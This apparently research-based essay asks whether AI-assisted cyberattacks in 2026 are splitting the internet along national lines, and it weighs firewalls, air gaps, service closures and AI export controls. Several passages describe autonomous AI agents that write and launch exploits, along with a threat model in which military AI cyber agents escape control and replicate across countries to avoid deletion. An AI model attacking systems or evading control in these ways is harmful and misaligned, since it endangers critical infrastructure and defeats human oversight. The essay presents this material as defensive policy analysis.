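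A free firewall would have to stop more than two thirds of the foreign damage to beat the joint clean-up. A perfect one would have to cost less than $2 million a year, including the value of any trade and software updates it blocked. The case for staying connected therefore depends on how well firewalls work and whether the two countries could agree on a joint clean-up. If they are enemies and can't agree, an imperfect firewall may be the best available option.

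Some security spending makes neighbours less safe. *The Adversarial Discount* models attackers who switch targets when an organisation strengthens its defences. In this model, organisations spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on detecting attacks together. Countries might do the same if a successful national firewall sent attackers to a neighbouring country. Cleaning up hijacked devices avoids this problem because it removes machines that attackers could use against anyone.

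### What a national gateway would break

The Internet Society's case against separation starts from how the network works. *The Internet’s Five Critical Properties* lists what a network needs in order to be part of the internet:

- a common protocol that lets any network join
- building blocks that engineers can replace and reuse
- local management of each network, with one shared routing system
- addresses and names that mean the same thing everywhere
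- no built-in purpose, so that the same connection can carry email, films or a medical appointment

Engineers can replace the internet's building blocks one at a time, which helps security. For example, they are gradually moving from TCP, an old method of carrying data, to QUIC, which encrypts it by default. But the lack of a central authority makes some improvements slow. Moore noted in 2010 that few networks had adopted secure versions of the routing and domain name systems, since the benefits would not appear until many others had switched too.

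In *How To Protect the Internet from Becoming the Splinternet* (2022), the Internet Society warns that the internet could break into isolated networks controlled by governments or companies. It blames both governments that shut down their connections and sanctions that cut Russian networks off from internet infrastructure. It asks companies that run this infrastructure not to leave countries for political reasons.

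The society has applied these ideas to a security measure in Nepal. The country's National Cyber Security Policy called for a government-owned internal network and a national gateway for all international traffic. In their *Internet Impact Brief* (2024), Wan, Biyani and colleagues warned that the plan would create single points of failure and give the government a place to inspect traffic and weaken encryption. They instead recommended more international routes for Nepal, which is landlocked and buys most of its bandwidth through India.

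Nepal had published no details of the gateway, so the brief could only predict its effects. Its point about failures is stronger than its point about encryption, because a fault or an attack at a single gateway could cut off the whole country, while the effect on encryption would depend on how the government used its new equipment.

This reasoning counts most against national firewalls and shutdowns. A law that requires a public cloud provider to be European leaves all five properties intact. Hisham Ibrahim writes on the website of the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East that worries about depending on too few suppliers are legitimate. He wants countries to build their own capacity "without turning sovereignty into isolation".

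### Connections also spread harm

The links that carry warnings and patches also carry attacks, and a single failure can spread further as organisations depend more on one another. Supporters of a connected internet admit this. FIRST lists "deepening technical interdependence" as one of three main challenges, because a flaw in one service can have unexpected effects elsewhere. November's outages, which James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations blamed on rushed patching, are a recent example.

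Defenders' openness can directly help attackers. *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system discovered by Google that appeared to focus on French websites and had configuration notes in Russian. It compared popular web software before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. Companies can take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw, which gives such a system plenty of time to attack.

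Supporters of connection can reply that the damage in these cases came through shared software. A country with a national firewall would have the same flaws if it ran the same programs, and attackers could still study the public patch. Defenders may also have to protect thousands of systems, and an attacker needs only one way in. A firewall with gaps could therefore add one step for attackers while delaying updates for everyone behind it.

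Cooperation between countries can also help police act against some attackers. In autumn 2026, police in nine countries seized 235 servers behind three malware operations, and 84 parties have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. But Croucher points out that this protection ends where nobody can enforce the law. A newer United Nations treaty has three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

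The reply is stronger against national firewalls than against efforts to rely on fewer foreign suppliers. It also isn't a reason to run a power station's controls over the same connections the public uses.

### Claims that evidence can test

The argument for connection depends on five factual claims, and evidence could count against each of them:

1. **Borders hinder defenders more than attackers.** This would be wrong if countries with strict gateways suffered fewer break-ins and still installed patches as quickly as others.
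2. **Weakly defended countries endanger the rest.** This would be doubtful if most attacks passed through rented or hijacked machines in rich, well-defended countries.
3. **Foreign research and warnings speed up defence.** If so, countries that lose them should take longer to detect attacks and fix flaws.
4. **Losing the best defensive tools leads to more successful attacks.** Mosk has shown a gap in the number of flaws found, but not yet in break-ins.
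5. **Rival governments will keep cooperating.** Kaspersky's suspension counts against this. Komaitis is pessimistic about UN talks on state behaviour online, but they did produce a consensus report in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* (2025).

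## The argument for isolating critical systems, not countries

Supporters of isolating critical systems would put the border around a power station or a hospital and leave the country's connections alone. Their best argument is that a small border is much easier to keep closed. A country exchanges traffic with millions of foreign machines for purposes such as trade, phone calls and software updates, so a national firewall has to let most of it through or do great damage. The computers that run a power station's turbines need to exchange only a few kinds of message with a few known machines, so their operator can block everything else and lose little. A border around the power station also helps protect it from attackers in the same country, whose traffic never crosses a national gateway.

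The novelist Robin Sloan puts the argument most bluntly in *The Galactica option* (2026), which asks whether the rush to strengthen defences should include the choice to "just disconnect it". The title refers to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives a surprise attack by machines because its computers are not networked.

Sloan thinks that many things, such as home refrigerators, cars and electricity substations, went online only because they could. Some of these would be much easier to disconnect than others. A refrigerator can cool food offline, but grid companies use their links to substations to spot faults and switch power between lines, and without them they would have to send crews by road. Sloan accepts that connections have benefits but thinks the danger now outweighs them in many cases. Whether it does has to be judged for each system, and the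 benefits can be large for the most important ones.

### What each barrier stops

Operators have four main ways to separate a system from the people who might attack it, and attackers have found a way past each.

An air-gapped system has no cable or wireless link to outside networks, so people have to carry data in and out by hand. Sloan estimates that an air gap makes a system about 1,000 times more secure. The figure is a guess, but there is good reason to expect a large effect against AI agents in particular. Online, they can repeat a failed attempt with almost no effort. With an air gap, someone has to carry a device inside for each attempt. AI has done little to help with that, though it may make employees easier to trick.

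Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, shows how an attack can cross an air gap. It hit Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz (Sloan names Fordo, another Iranian plant). It probably came in on USB sticks, copied itself between Windows computers, and searched for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the centrifuges' controllers. It then made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens displayed normal readings. The attackers could not count on sending it commands inside the plant, so they had to plan the sabotage in advance, which took detailed knowledge of the equipment. Attackers would need less planning with a program that could make its own decisions, if the isolated computers were powerful enough to run it.

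Isolated machines still need patches, and engineers bring these in on the same kinds of USB sticks and laptops that an attacker would use. Operators who avoid this risk by never updating leave old flaws in place for anyone who does get in.

Segmentation divides an organisation's network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. Suppose a hospital receptionist opens an infected email attachment. On an undivided network, the attacker can move from that computer to the patient records and then to the scanners. On a segmented network, the computer can reach only the appointments system, and the attacker has to find another flaw there to go further. Segmentation doesn't prevent the first break-in, and it fails if the same administrator password works in every segment, because an attacker who steals it can enter them all.

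An allowlist, which blocks every connection not on it, suits machines with few, predictable contacts, such as a pump that reports to one control room. It doesn't protect them when an attacker takes over a permitted contact. In 2020, for example, customers of the American company SolarWinds installed a legitimate update that hackers had inserted malicious code into. Stolen passwords and access keys cause a similar problem when the list is of people instead of machines. In one recent AI-powered campaign, attackers stole 50,000 such secrets from 400 organisations, according to *AI-powered hacks cripple government services* (Cimpanu, 2026).

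Blocking by location applies the idea of a national border to a single website or service. The server looks up the country of each visitor's IP address in a database and refuses visitors from abroad. This probably removes a lot of crude automated traffic. But an attacker can rent a server in the target's country within minutes, or use residential proxies, which make foreign traffic look like it comes from a local household. The block also refuses legitimate users who are travelling abroad.

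Operators usually combine these barriers, but a second barrier adds much less if the same attack can defeat both. If segmentation and an allowlist each stopped 90% of intruders and failed independently, together they would stop 99%. But one stolen administrator's account might get an intruder past both.

### Working without the network

If every barrier can fail, a power station also needs a way to operate after an attacker has got in. This is the main practical advice in Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), and it connects isolation to preventing AI disasters as well as to ordinary cybersecurity.

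Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, worry about AI systems that plan and carry out military cyberattacks without human direction. In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want such weapons as a cheap deterrent, and to deploy them before testing them properly. If one escaped control, it could copy itself to computers in many countries and store its parts in several places, so deleting some copies would not stop it. Running a large model in scattered pieces would be slow and unreliable, but they think a well-funded state could solve these engineering problems within a few years. No government could remove such a system by cutting one link, so water and power companies would have to keep working while it was still active.

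They recommend segmentation, so that a program that gets into a water treatment controller cannot reach the power grid. They also want hand-operated local controls, paper copies of vital records, manual signalling, and recovery procedures that work without a network. The aim is for a system under attack to lose some functions without failing completely, and they don't propose a general return to manual work.

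Evidence from Ukraine suggests that manual control helps companies recover from cyberattacks. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers there, and the electricity companies restored it within hours by sending staff to operate the equipment by hand. A company that had automated everything and stopped training people for manual work would have taken longer.

An example in Dubber and Lazar's own paper shows a limit to paper backups. They imagine an AI agent ordered to disrupt an election. It reads the electoral commission's stolen documents, learns that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the servers and backups eight days before. Operators who rely on paper backups would therefore need to print them often and on an unpredictable schedule.

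Most of this advice is old, as Dubber and Lazar acknowledge, but operators have often ignored it because of the cost or because they trusted their outer defences. A water company can start isolating its systems without a new law or an international agreement, which gives isolation a practical advantage over national firewalls. Supporters of isolation still have to explain who will pay.

### The closures of autumn 2026

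Governments that came under attack in autumn 2026 mostly closed individual services and left their countries connected. The closures lasted from a few days to about four weeks.

On 21 October, when PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, the US National Security Agency (2026) advised organisations that could not update immediately to take the affected systems offline until they could fix them. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a working exploit had already appeared online that week. According to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026), websites were going offline temporarily while administrators dealt with the flaws. This kind of closure is the easiest to defend, because the danger was specific and the closure could end as soon as someone installed the patch. The agency also told organisations to replace versions of PHP too old to receive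 the patch.

Poland switched off ePUAP, its platform for submitting official documents, on 10 November, after officials had already detected and stopped an attack. A ministry spokesperson said the shutdown was a precaution (Antoniuk, *Poland shuts down government services platform ePUAP following cyberattack*, 2026). Citizens and public offices lost access to their official electronic mailboxes. People also had trouble applying for identity cards, reporting the sale of a car and registering a birth online. Those services were working again by 16 November (4lomza.pl, *Najważniejsze e-usługi przywrócone po cyberataku. ePUAP jeszcze nie w pełni sprawny*, 2026), and the rest by 19 November, nine days after the shutdown (Money.pl, *ePUAP wrócił po 9 dniach. Jest komunikat ministerstwa*, 2026).

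Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, identified an attack on 26 November. The next day it announced that it had taken some online services offline as a precaution and that regular payments would continue (DWP, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, said that claimants could not make new claims or update their details online. Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back online on 2 December. Online services for pensions and a disability benefit were still down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. A day later, the department was warning that access to Universal Credit might come and go, according to Peters's *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (2026).

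Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled the attack, citing its speed. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government has not explained whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. The department had found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data.

Canada warned on 30 November that some public websites might go offline during patching. Officials had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks and suspected AI-enabled tools. The foreign ministry had discovered a breach of its online export permit system on 25 November, closed the system, and restored it by 28 November, according to *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026). Markovic also lists the US Financial Crimes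 Enforcement Network among the agencies that closed some of their systems. The longest of these closures was at the European Commission, which detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October, shut several applications, and had restored most of them by 19 November, according to the Associated Press report *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (Gillies, 2026).

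All of these closures did far less damage than cutting off a country would have. Britain's case is the most encouraging, because the department could keep paying people while its websites were down. But Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack* includes guidance on missing payments, backdating new claims and avoiding penalties, so the charity at least expected some people to lose money.

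It is harder to tell whether the closures prevented any harm. Polish officials said the attack had failed before they switched the platform off. They may still have been right to check it, since they could not be sure nobody was inside. But if the attackers only wanted to disrupt the Polish state, the shutdown gave them nine days of disruption even though their attack had failed. Cheap AI agents could exploit this by setting off alarms at many agencies at once.

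Isolation is also of limited use for public services. A benefits website can't be air-gapped because it has to be open to the public, and the same is partly true of hospitals, which exchange test results and prescriptions with other organisations. Such systems can either stay open with more risk or offer less. Ghana did a version of the second when it lowered transaction limits after cyberattacks on banks, according to Cimpanu. Lower limits reduce how much a thief can take at once, and customers keep most of the service.

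### A gated internet

If the attacks continue, operators may make some of their temporary barriers permanent. Azhar predicts a safer, less open internet, partly because so many of its users will be machines. The internet's designers let anyone connect, and AI agents now do so in large numbers, some of them looking for ways to break in. Azhar reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, expects agents to outnumber human users by 1,000 to one within five years. Website owners would then have a strong reason to turn away visitors who cannot show who they are.

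Companies such as Cloudflare can do this for them by placing their own servers between a website and its visitors. These servers inspect each request and can demand a login or some other check before passing it on. Because one company may protect many websites, it can spot campaigns spread too thinly for any single site to notice. Cloudflare is Prince's company and sells this protection, which is a reason to treat his forecast with some caution. Attackers with stolen accounts can also get past login walls, as they can allowlists.

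A temporary closure is not lasting fragmentation. Poland's platform closed to everyone, at home and abroad, and later reopened. Permanent login walls fit the definition better, because they reduce the traffic and data that parts of the internet exchange. In the categories of Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, they would be commercial fragmentation. They would mainly divide people with an accepted identity from people without one, wherever they live.

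Private barriers could still produce national borders. If every Polish bank, hospital and ministry separately blocked foreign addresses, a Pole living in London would face something close to a national firewall, even without a law requiring one. If websites accepted only national identity cards as proof of identity, foreigners would be shut out too. Countries could also become dependent on the companies that run these barriers. Cloudflare is American, and a government that already fears the US could cut off its email or cloud services would have the same reason to want a domestic provider.

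A login wall would also be harder to reverse than a closure. People who needed the Polish ministry's platform pressed the ministry to reopen it. A login wall mostly inconveniences the people it turns away, and the website's owner may never hear from them.

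## Are AI attacks driving countries apart online?

Governments that closed services during the autumn attacks reopened most of them within weeks. Laws and orders last longer, and in 2025 and 2026 several governments adopted or proposed new ones that let less data or technology cross their borders. Most of these measures had other causes, although some look like a reaction to the attacks because they became public in October 2026, while AI-assisted attacks were spreading.

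Two dates help show which government actions were responses to AI attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed governments how well AI could find software flaws, and in September, according to the British agency, attacks began to rise. A government that acted before April cannot have been reacting to this wave, while one that acted over the summer may have feared it. Acting after September proves little by itself, because officials usually take months to draft a rule. Governments' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, since "security" is easier to defend in public than helping local companies. If the same government, or a similar one, had taken the same step before April, that would be stronger evidence, and would suggest that AI attacks were not the main reason.

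### America's ban on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying and remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for cheap open-weight models. The order applies to 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Agencies must also remove other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, so they have to find out whether the software they buy uses it.

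The Department of Homeland Security's reasons for ordering federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek had little to do with AI hacking. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order, which is dated 24 July, weeks before attacks began to rise. Officials wrote that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the authorities can demand access to private companies' systems, and that federal employees' prompts could give China useful intelligence. They also warned that the models might contain malware and that researchers had found critical flaws in the company's iPhone app.

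These are security reasons, but they concern what a product might do to its users. They also fit some of the banned products better than others. A DeepSeek model running on an American server doesn't have to send anything to China, so the department's case for banning such products has to rely on its weaker claim that the model itself may be unsafe.

American officials had been restricting Chinese AI for well over a year. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February 2025, citing access by the Chinese government and several security flaws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Texas and New York also restricted it, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against Chinese AI models in general, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to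 Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that month. In December 2025, Congress passed a law on DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems.

The law behind the order dates from 2018 and grew out of a 2017 ban on Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Officials first used it in 2025, to exclude the software company Acronis from intelligence contracts, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes.

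The federal ban would therefore almost certainly have happened without the attack wave. Its immediate effect was probably small, since ChinaTechNews found no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek in its working systems. The ban may matter more to companies that sell software to the government. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that Americans outside government can still use the company's models.

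### The order that AI hacking did cause

The measure most clearly linked to AI hacking was a US order in June that cut off allies as well as rivals from an AI model. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using the model, citing reports that people could override its safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

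*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived on 12 June and also covered Mythos 5, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

Commerce often sends such letters to American chip companies, requiring licences for sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner and a product that had not been under export controls. The department soon relaxed it, and by 30 June had authorised release to particular trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

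Officials issued the order after Mythos and gave hacking as the reason, and they had no other obvious reason to issue it. But they issued it before the autumn attacks, in response to what a model could do, and it restricted what left the country rather than filtering what came in. As a result, foreign defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software.

This suggests that AI hacking could drive countries apart indirectly. One government fears misuse of a model and cuts off foreigners, and other governments then decide they need their own models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Gomez had a commercial reason to say so, since Cohere sells competing models, but a foreign customer who lost access that Friday evening could easily agree. A country that responded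 by building its own AI stack might not mention cyberattacks in its law, so the connection wouldn't show up in a count of the reasons governments give.

### China's draft export controls

China's proposal of 16 October is harder to classify because officials gave several reasons for it. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

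Two of the AI entries deal directly with hacking. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for China's state news agency in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, write that the ministries would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require licences for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson told them that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the danger would grow if non-state groups obtained the tools. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, the abilities of models like Mythos had worried Beijing. Concern about AI hacking is probably why these two entries are on the list.

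China would very likely have extended its list of export-controlled technologies this year even without the autumn attacks. The attacks don't explain why the draft also covers designs for stacked AI chips, voice recognition and a promising type of solar cell, in which Chinese companies lead the world. The commerce ministry called the revision routine, one of many since 2001 and aimed at no country, and noted that other major economies also control exports, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the controls would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Reuters reported in July, before the attacks, that Chinese authorities had also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to their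 best models.

The exemptions leave wide gaps for hackers. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would not cover technology that developers have already published, which presumably includes the open-weight model GLM 5.3. New open-source releases would get almost automatic approval. Foreign companies would need a licence mainly to run a restricted model on their own machines. The ministry says it has set technical thresholds for most entries, but a general-purpose model can write exploits even if nobody designed it to generate malware.

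This arrangement suits a government that wants Chinese AI companies to keep selling abroad but keep their most valuable methods in China. The proposals are also still a draft, and public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final rules are published, companies only have to register exports of the listed technologies.

### Sorting the measures

European governments signed their declaration on digital sovereignty in November 2025, and the European Commission proposed its sovereignty rules for public-sector cloud services in June 2026, two months after Mythos. Officials argued for sovereignty mainly because they feared Washington could switch off American services. The order against Anthropic probably came too late to shape the rules, which would have taken months to draft, but it gave their supporters a good example.

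| Measure | When officials acted | Main reasons they gave | Likely role of AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state bans on DeepSeek | Early 2025 | Data reaching China, security flaws | None |
| US order on Mythos and Fable | June 2026 | Misuse of the models for hacking | Main cause |
| European rules on public cloud services | Proposed June 2026 | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Small |
| US federal ban on DeepSeek | Signed July 2026, public in October | Data reaching China, security flaws | Little or none |
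| China's export controls | Draft, October 2026 | Preventing misuse of AI, routine revision | Explains some entries |

Both measures with a strong link to hacking are export restrictions. Neither is a barrier to incoming traffic, which is what people who expect AI attacks to push countries behind national firewalls have been looking for.

### Data laws and shutdowns

Other kinds of fragmentation were growing long before AI could hack. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) cites a count of nearly 100 data localization measures in force in about 40 countries by early 2023. The paper attributes their spread to fear of foreign surveillance, concern for privacy, hopes for local industry and the wish for national control, and notes that many emerging economies copied other countries' laws. The count is almost four years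 old, so it cannot show whether governments adopted such laws faster after spring 2026.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo also describe a case in which attacks made a country rely more on connections abroad. After Russia invaded in 2022, missiles and hackers both threatened Ukraine's computers, so Ukraine changed its rules to let it store government data in foreign clouds. Iran cut itself off under attack, and Ukraine may have responded differently because it had friendly countries willing to host its data.

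Internet shutdowns have also increased. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 75 in 2016, 283 in 2023 and 304 in 2024, when governments in 54 countries imposed them. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports an even higher total for 2025. Access Now includes regional shutdowns and blocks on single platforms, so its totals are far higher than the Internet Society's count of nationwide shutdowns.

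York, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, blames politics for the shutdowns. Authorities in India and elsewhere now routinely cut connections during protests and unrest. The record year for shutdowns ended before Mythos appeared, so the 2026 attacks cannot have caused the record. The full count for 2026 won't be available until next year and will need careful reading, because Iran's long blackout and a morning's disconnection for school exams each count as one shutdown.

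### What organisations had already changed

Before the attack wave, tension between states was already changing how companies defended themselves. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), published in January, found that 91% of the largest organisations it surveyed had changed their cybersecurity strategies because of geopolitical volatility. Among organisations of all sizes, 64% were preparing for politically motivated attacks, such as espionage or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

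These figures don show that nine in ten big organisations were cutting foreign ties, because changing a strategy can mean hiring more analysts or buying better warnings from abroad as well as dropping a foreign supplier. The answers do give some evidence about timing, since respondents already named geopolitics as the top influence on how they managed cyber risk, while 94% expected AI to be the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity over the coming year.

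The survey gives no support to the idea that the countries most afraid of attack close their networks first. Only 13% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean were confident that their country could protect its critical infrastructure, compared with 84% in the Middle East and North Africa, where several governments filter the internet heavily. This is weak evidence, because filtering may itself make people feel safe, or unwilling to criticise their government in a survey.

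### A forecast of a divided internet

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *A Fragmented World*, a story for planning exercises about how the internet might split. It is set in January 2026, so readers can now compare it with what happened. CISA stressed that the events were hypothetical and not the government's position.

In the story, Chinese state hackers have spent years diverting internet traffic by manipulating the Border Gateway Protocol. In 2022 one attempt goes wrong and sends a large part of the world's traffic through a Chinese provider for almost an hour, in the middle of the Western working day. The outages cost billions of dollars. Frightened governments then turn inward:

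- The European Union protects its own technology suppliers.
- India, Japan and Indonesia pass data localization laws.
- Russia and Iran build separate networks, at great expense.
- Others, including Britain and Australia, cut off part of their networks, mostly with firewalls that filter foreign traffic.

In this fictional scenario, the internet is slower and less reliable by 2026. Emails arrive late, and people who type a correct address sometimes reach the wrong website. One government in the scenario has also shut down its internet for several days to hide its treatment of protesters.

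Some of what CISA imagined has happened. Russia and Iran have built the means to separate their networks, Europe is proposing to favour its own suppliers for sensitive public services, and governments shut down the internet during protests. But Britain and Australia have not closed off their networks, Japan has campaigned for data to flow across borders, and email is as fast as ever. The routing disaster has not happened either. Much of the separation that CISA imagined as a response to one great attack happened without one, which is evidence against attacks being its main cause.

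The autumn of 2026 brought a real shock, though a different one from the shock in CISA's fictional scenario, and governments responded by closing services for days or weeks. It is too early to conclude that they will stop there, because they have had about three months to react, compared with almost four years for the governments in the scenario.

The story also raises the possibility that AI attacks do more to preserve online borders than to create them. A European official remarks that governments have little incentive to reverse course after spending so much on their firewalls. An internet executive replies that the economic losses will eventually exceed what it would cost to abandon them. AI attacks would strengthen the official's argument, so borders that governments built for censorship or trade could last longer.

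### Cooperation during the same months

The United States and China began talking more about AI while they restricted each other's technology. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. They had already agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that on 20 October China's commerce ministry condemned the DeepSeek ban and, in the same statement, said it hoped Washington would "make good use" of the AI dialogue.

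The European Union's cybersecurity agency agreed to help run the CVE programme. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. China's draft export rules would give easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, though that could also draw those countries towards Chinese technology and away from other countries' technology.

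Talking is much easier for governments than changing their laws, so a dialogue is weaker evidence than a ban. Still, if AI attacks were mainly pushing countries apart, the two biggest rivals would be unlikely to open an incident channel in the same month that attacks began to rise. More plausibly, governments avoid their rivals' products because they distrust the rivals, and talk to them about AI because they fear the technology.

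### What would settle the question

Looking at whom new barriers exclude would help show whether governments are responding mainly to AI attacks or to rival states. AI agents can attack from any country, so a government worried mainly about AI hacking would have reason to restrict traffic or technology from everywhere, while one worried mainly about a rival would name that rival. The June order covered every foreigner, while the DeepSeek ban covers one Chinese company and its affiliates. If most measures in 2027 look like the DeepSeek ban, rivalry between states is the better explanation.

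Comparing countries would provide stronger evidence. Britain, Canada, Japan and Poland all suffered visible attacks in the autumn. Over the next two years, researchers could check whether these countries adopt more localization laws, foreign-traffic filters or rules favoring domestic suppliers than similar countries that suffered less. They would have to account for plans that predate September, and for Poland's position next to Russia, which gives it other reasons to adopt such measures.

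Better counts would also help. They would include the month in which each government proposed a measure, its stated reasons, and enough earlier years to show the existing trend. A sharp rise after April 2026, concentrated in measures that officials justified by AI hacking, would support the theory. If the old trend continued, AI would look more like a new argument for policies that governments already wanted.

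The indirect route through suppliers needs a different kind of evidence. Countries that lost access to Anthropic's models in June may now pay for models of their own. Their budget documents and parliamentary debates should show whether they did so because of the letter. If many did, AI hacking would have helped divide the internet without any attacks on those countries.

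## Do national firewalls and shutdowns stop attacks?

National firewalls and shutdowns don't stop every attack, and it is hard to tell how many they do stop because governments rarely publish anything that would show this. Iran is the hardest test, because it cut off nearly all foreign traffic for more than 100 days in 2026, when other states had strong reasons to hack it. China and Russia have filtered foreign traffic selectively for years. Attackers have hit important organisations in all three countries, though the barriers may still have stopped many other attacks.

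### Four ways to close a border

The crudest way to disconnect a country is to withdraw its route announcements, so that networks abroad have no path for sending it traffic. Iran did this to part of its address space during the protests of November 2019. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from IODA, an outage-tracking project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls this a "blunt force" tool because it leaves the affected networks with no connection at all.

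A government can also leave the route announcements in place and have engineers program the routers at the national gateway to discard packets without sending back an error message. Connection attempts from abroad then time out. This suits a government better than withdrawing routes because engineers can exempt chosen addresses. Observers who check only the announcements will also think the country is still online.

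Packet inspection is more selective. Equipment at the gateway reads part of each connection and blocks what its operators have banned. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes filtering methods in Iran much like those of China's firewall, including false answers to lookups of banned domain names.

A gateway can also use an allowlist. During the June 2025 war, Iran combined an allowlist with inspection to permit only certain kinds of traffic, and its international traffic fell by about 90%.

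Withdrawing routes or discarding every packet stops any attack that has to cross the gateway at that moment. Inspection stops only what the equipment can recognise, and a hacker's encrypted connection to a rented server looks much like a customer's. An allowlist blocks unlisted users, but an attacker can take over a permitted user's device. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) tracked 97 accounts in Iran's favoured group, which kept posting on foreign platforms while most of the country was offline. An attacker who took over one of their owners' devices might have been able to use it to cross the border.

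None of the four methods removes an attacker who is already inside or affects a connection that bypasses the gateway. Filterwatch, which monitors internet policy in Iran, reports that smuggled Starlink satellite terminals kept thousands of people online in January 2026. Spies could also have used these terminals to get online.

Aceto and colleagues reconstructed how Iran combined several shutdown methods on 8 January 2026, as protests spread. The state company that runs the gateway first withdrew nearly all of Iran's routes for IPv6, the newer address system. Filterwatch thinks the company did this because its inspection equipment struggles with IPv6, and the change pushed users onto IPv4, where the authorities could watch them more easily. IPv4 traffic began to fall about five hours later and reached almost nothing a little over two hours after that. Most IPv4 addresses stayed announced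 throughout, so the company must have been blocking the traffic at the gateway.

The authorities also cut Iran's own domestic network and many landlines, which they had left running during the June 2025 war. Some domestic services were down for more than a week. The shutdown disrupted Iranian businesses' online work about as much as a cyberattack could have.

### Iran's shutdowns, measured from abroad

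The most detailed measurements come from Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*. The two researchers, at Carleton University in Canada, combined three sources of data:

- **Scans.** The company Censys scans the whole internet and records which machines answer. They used 178 daily counts for Iran, from January to June 2026, with Turkey as a control.
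- **Route announcements.** Public archives show which Iranian address blocks foreign networks could see in 2019, 2022 and 2026.
- **Test connections.** From April, they tried to connect to one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks, from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York.

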